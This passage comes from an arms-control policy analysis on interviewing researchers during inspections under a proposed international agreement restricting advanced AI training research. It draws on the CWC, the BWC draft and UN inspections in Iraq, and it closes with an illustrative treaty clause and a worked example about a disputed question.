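The inspectors' mandate should be as specific as circumstances allow. UNMOVIC drew this lesson from Iraq, where it found that both sides could exploit loose language. The mandate there concerned weapons of mass destruction, and disputes arose when inspectors wanted to visit sites that held conventional munitions. An AI company could similarly object if inspectors investigating a banned training method began asking about its next product.

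A specific mandate is harder to write when the ban is vague. The draft agreement would restrict improvements to training methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and two competent researchers could disagree about whether an experiment did that. A division of the coalition's technical body would interpret the categories and could change them. A mandate should therefore use the definitions in force when the research took place, and translate them into features that a researcher can recognise. The same division could rule within hours on objections that a question is irrelevant, a role that neither treaty's interview clause assigns to anyone.

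A violator can also use a specific mandate to work out which files to delete. Under the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft, the host state receives the mandate at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. Inspectors of AI research could send a general description with the notice and supply the details once the files are secure.

### Researchers without a facility

The term "facility personnel" works for a chemical plant, where the operators have to be near the reactors, but it fits AI research badly. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft would require all three governments to prevent the work if it was prohibited, but it does not settle which of them must make the employee available for an interview.

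If inspectors visited the data centre in this example, its personnel would be technicians who might not know what the chips were doing. The researcher would work for a different employer at another location. An AI agreement should instead define interviewees by their involvement in the research and require the state where a person is located to make that person available. The definition should include people who approved an experiment, bought chips for it or kept the computers running, even if they have since changed jobs.

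Iraq shows why all members need to share this duty. The United Nations (2006) counted more than 2,000 managers, scientists, engineers and technicians who had worked directly on Iraq's chemical, biological and banned missile programmes. Access to staff of every grade was critical for establishing the technical details. But the Iraqi body that dealt with inspectors largely controlled that access, and it often claimed that people were dead or abroad. Iraq had also hired foreign experts, and inspectors could reach them only to the extent that the experts' own governments cooperated.

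Finding the right names may be easier in AI research. Software teams normally record who changed which file, and developers often publish lists of contributors. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A covert team wouldn't publish a list, but inspectors could compare earlier lists with current employment records and ask where people had gone. The draft agreement also suggests monitoring the employment status of researchers who used to work on restricted topics. Ordinary records can help too. In 1995 a telephone directory helped inspectors map Iraq's military industries.

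The broader definition would cover thousands of people, so the mandate has to narrow it. Inspectors investigating one experiment should be able to question anyone connected with it, but should not have a general right to summon the company's whole workforce.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The CWC's interview clause lets the host state object to a question only on the grounds that it is irrelevant. AI companies would probably want more protection for the small but valuable algorithmic secrets that Scher describes. An inspector who learned how a rival trains its models could take the idea home without writing anything down. Knowing how a plant makes a chemical can also be valuable, but using that knowledge generally requires access to a chemical plant.

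The BWC draft, by contrast, makes it too easy to block questions on grounds of secrecy. Almost any detailed answer about a training method touches on commercial information, so a company's government could object to nearly every important question. A better rule would let inspectors pursue a question after a secrecy objection, but only in a form that the researcher can answer with "yes", "no" or "I do not know".

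The agreement would have to cap the number of yes-or-no questions. Ten answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, and twenty between more than a million, so a patient interviewer could reconstruct a method one answer at a time. Baker and colleagues apply similar reasoning to human auditors who test a company's code. The auditors would have to see some intermediate results, but limiting the information in those results would limit how much could leak.

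Questions can also give away information. If an inspector describes a banned method in enough detail to ask about it, an innocent researcher learns the method, and a guilty one learns what the inspectors know. Asking about a feature of the experiment, such as whether it used chips at more than one site, is safer.

The draft agreement requires both the inspected and requesting states to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. A government could use this veto to keep out people with ties to a rival company, but also to reject skilled interviewers. The CWC's rule, which allows objections only before a state has notice of the inspection, is a better compromise.

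### Three designs for presence

Of the three designs, requiring a host representative at every interview protects the host state most. The representative can interrupt before an interviewee reveals a secret, and 193 states already accept this rule in the CWC. The design would work adequately at a cooperative company, but not against a secret state project.

Few officials understand AI training code, so a government may well send someone from the company under suspicion to represent it at an interview. That person can recognise a trade secret, but may also be the interviewee's boss. An agreement could bar the company's employees and lawyers from representing the state. The official would then be less intimidating to the researcher but also worse at spotting secrets, which some governments might refuse to accept.

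Letting the interviewee choose, as the BWC draft does in field investigations, is fair only if the choice is free. In Iraq, the inspectors had no good way to tell whether it was. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* describes a man who arrived with an official for a private interview at a Baghdad hotel and insisted on having a witness. He may have wanted the witness or been ordered to ask for one. An AI researcher might worry less about prison and more about their career, but asking for privacy would still draw attention.

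This design poses a moderate risk to secrets, because the people who choose a private interview may be the most willing to talk about everything. Its chance of acceptance is hard to judge because negotiators wrote it only for field investigations, in a draft that never became law.

Under the remaining design, everyone the inspectors select attends alone, so nobody has to ask for privacy. The two sides agree on the topics in advance, which lets the host state know what to expect but also gives it time to prepare its staff.

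Interviews can be useful even when the interviewees have been prepared. The United Nations found that Iraqis coached by their government still contradicted one another, which exposed gaps in their cover stories and helped inspectors decide where to look and whom to question next. But even after a senior defection in 1995, Iraq answered only specific questions about how its programmes were organised and rarely volunteered anything. A list of exact questions would let a host state answer just as narrowly without breaching the agreement, which is another reason to agree only on topics.

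This rough comparison assumes that five people know of a banned experiment. As in the earlier illustrations, each would independently reveal it with probability 0.02 in front of an official and 0.20 in an unrestricted private interview. If given the choice, one in four would accept a private interview, roughly the rate in Iraq. Agreeing the topics in advance is assumed to halve the private-interview probability to 0.10. The percentages follow from these assumptions, and the other two columns are judgements.

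| Design | Chance that at least one person reveals the experiment | Risk to secrets | Chance that states accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host representative always present | 10% | Low | Good, since CWC members already do |
| Interviewee's choice | 29% | Moderate | Fair for witnesses, lower for a company's own researchers |
| Private, on agreed topics | 41% | Moderate, and high if questions are open-ended | Low at first, better if it applies equally to both sides |

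Each additional private interview adds to the risk of leaking valuable methods, because nearly all the interviewees will be innocent people who know them. Suppose each private interview has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking an important method. Privately interviewing all of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies once a year would leak about five methods a year. Privately interviewing a random 1,000 would leak about one and, on the assumptions above, would be as likely to expose a secret team as supervised interviews with all 5,000.

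An AI agreement could therefore keep the representative for routine visits, where researchers mostly explain permitted work, and use private interviews on agreed topics when inspectors have grounds for suspicion. Governments would find this hard to accept. The nearest precedent is Iraq, which agreed to private interviews under threat of war. Unlike Iraq, though, the United States and China would each get access to the other's researchers in return for exposing their own.

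### Checking answers against code and computing records

Chemical samples are useful partly because they give inspectors evidence independent of the host state's records. For example, residue in a pipe can contradict a logbook. Inspectors of AI research would mostly have to check interview answers against the company's own records, so they would need several kinds of record that are difficult to falsify together.

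Suppose a researcher says that an experiment in March compared two ways of filtering training data and used 64 chips for six days. Inspectors could check this in four steps:

1. They compare the claim with the data centre's register of chip use, which should show 9,216 chip-hours (64 chips for 144 hours). Scher and Thiergart describe a system of this kind, in which a data centre accounts for its chips' time to show that too little remains for a violation.
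2. They examine the code. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their software. The signatures would expose later changes, though they would not prove that the ledger was complete.
3. They run part of the experiment again, in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results with the company's.
4. They look for other traces, such as a research plan registered beforehand, notes of a meeting or a colleague's separate account.

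An AI system could do much of the reading. Scher proposes automated reviews that report only findings relevant to compliance, for example that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm. This would protect secrets much better than showing the code to a foreign inspector. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system had reviewed the right code and nobody had tricked it.

UN inspectors in Iraq needed a similar mix of evidence to uncover work on the nerve agent VX. Purchase records showed that Iraq had acquired large quantities of ingredients, according to the United Nations (2005), and interviews helped identify gaps in its declarations. Defectors supplied information about putting VX into weapons, and samples contained its breakdown products. In AI research, rerunning an experiment is probably the closest equivalent to taking a sample. It is a weaker test because it can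 show that the declared code produces the declared result, but not that the company ran nothing else.

Small experiments are particularly hard to detect. A cluster of 1,000 chips provides 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. A banned experiment that used eight of those chips all month would take 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent. If repairs and idle time left 2 per cent of the chip-hours unexplained, two such experiments could fit within that share. Baker and colleagues consider external measurements of chip activity most suitable where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern, but it would be a major concern under a research ban.

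Some experiments would not appear in any register, because the draft agreement requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and much algorithmic research needs less. Interviews would be most valuable for this smaller-scale work, because there may be little other evidence, but the answers would also be the hardest to check.

Missing records can provide a lead. By March 2003, Iraq had named many people who took part in destroying its weapons in 1991. Blix reasoned that if it could name them in such detail, it must have records of what they destroyed. Inspectors could apply the same logic to a researcher who remembers an experiment's result but cannot point to a file, a message or a graph. The missing record would not prove anything, since people delete old work, but it would justify questioning the rest of the team.

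Interviews will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer employees will know what an experiment tested.

The 84-hour visit is too short for this kind of evidence. Inspectors may need weeks to go through code and computing records, and they will often think of their best questions afterwards. A suspected violator is unlikely to agree to extend the visit. A better timetable would have one round of interviews soon after notice, before people have had long to agree on a story, and another after the inspectors have studied the records.

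The records also need protection from the moment notice arrives. The draft agreement's checks on people and vehicles leaving a site would not be enough, because a researcher can delete a file without leaving the site. The BWC draft is weak on documents kept elsewhere, because investigators would have to know that they existed before they could see them. An AI agreement should cover records of the research wherever the company stores them.

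### An illustrative clause

This illustrative clause is not taken from any treaty or published proposal. It is meant for inspections based on suspicion and combines the CWC's procedure with private interviews on agreed topics.

1. Inspectors have the right to interview anyone who, since the ban took effect, has planned, approved, carried out or supported research covered by the inspection mandate, whoever employs that person.
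2. Each member state shall make such people on its territory available within 48 hours, and the host state shall furnish the information that the inspectors need. An interviewee may decline to answer.
3. On receiving notice of an inspection, the host state shall ensure that the organisation preserves its code, messages and computing records, wherever it stores them.
4. The inspectors shall give the host state a list of topics 24 hours before the first interview. They may ask any question within those topics, subject to paragraph 6.
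5. Interviews are private. The interviewee may bring an independent lawyer, but no representative of the host state or the organisation may attend.
6. If the host state objects that a topic is irrelevant, a neutral referee shall rule within 12 hours. If it objects that answers would reveal a secret, the inspectors may ask each interviewee up to ten questions on that topic, which the interviewee may answer with "yes", "no" or "I do not know". The inspectors may check the answers against the records by a method that protects the secret.
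7. If a question remains unanswered, the inspectors may put it to the host state without disclosing what any interviewee said. The host state shall reply within 24 hours and identify the supporting records.
8. The inspectors may interview the same person again within 30 days of receiving the records.
9. The inspectors shall report every refusal by a state or the organisation, and what it left unresolved. They shall not name interviewees or share interview notes with any government. Nobody may punish a person, or enforce a contract against one, for an answer.

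The figures are placeholders, and some of the provisions could fail. A referee chosen by the United States and China might be slow to rule against either. Agreed topics and a day's notice would let a company rehearse its staff. Paragraph 9 would conflict with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which requires the technical body to pass all its information to the American and Chinese governments, so interview notes would need an explicit exception.

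### One disputed question

Suppose an AI agreement prohibits decentralised training, in which separate groups of chips at different sites train a single model. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such methods if the methods could enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. A state suspects an AI company in another country of testing decentralised training in an experiment that the company declared as a test of data filtering. An inspector asks one of the company's researchers whether the experiment tested a prohibited training method, and the company's lawyer objects that any answer would reveal how the company trains its models.

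If the CWC's interview clause applied, the lawyer could be in the room as a representative of the host state. But that clause doesn't allow objections on grounds of secrecy, so the lawyer would have to argue that the question was irrelevant. The question is plainly relevant, and the team leader would say so. It would then go to the government in writing, and the government would probably ask the company how to reply. The inspectors might eventually receive a letter stating that the experiment concerned data filtering. They could check this official statement, but they would not have heard from the researcher. In a challenge inspection, the government could also negotiate limits on the interview, though it would have to offer another way of resolving the suspicion.

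Under the BWC draft, the researcher would have to consent to the interview. The draft expressly allows a legal adviser to attend, who could object to a question on commercial grounds without disputing its relevance. To pursue the question, the team leader would have to explain its relevance in writing, which could reveal why the inspectors suspected this experiment. The interview clause does not oblige the government to answer, so the matter could end with a note of the refusal.

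Under the illustrative clause, the lawyer would not be in the room. The company would have seen the topic, "training methods used in the March experiment", a day before the interview and could have asked its government to object. The referee would reject a claim of irrelevance. A claim of secrecy would limit the inspectors to ten closed questions, but the researcher could still answer them alone.

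The inspector would also do better to ask a question of fact, such as "Did the experiment train one model on chips at more than one site?", than to ask whether the method was prohibited. Whether a method is prohibited is a legal judgement, and the researcher might sincerely think that this one was not.

If the researcher says no, the inspectors can check the signed code and the network records. Regular traffic between two data centres during the experiment would be a reason for a second interview. If the researcher says yes, the inspectors still need the records, because the answer does not establish whether the method falls within the ban. If the researcher declines to answer, the inspectors can question colleagues or ask the government, which has 24 hours to reply.

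| | CWC | BWC draft | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the lawyer can object | In the interview, if the host state has named the lawyer as a representative | In the interview, as one of the host state's representatives | Through the host state, before the interview |
| Effect of a secrecy objection | Not a valid ground, but an objection to relevance moves the question into writing | The question moves into writing, with an explanation | The researcher gives only a short answer |
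| Who answers | The government | Possibly nobody | The researcher, if willing, and otherwise the government |
| Deadline for a written reply | None | None | 24 hours |
| Record of a refusal | Optional | Optional | Compulsory, including what it left unresolved |

The illustrative clause would help much less if the company had linked a few chips in one office with a few in another, with neither group large enough to require monitoring. There might be no network records to contradict a false "no", and the inspectors would have to hope that someone else on the team answered differently. A government running the project itself could also refuse to produce the researcher. That refusal would breach paragraph 2, and other governments could respond to it without first establishing what the experiment had tested.
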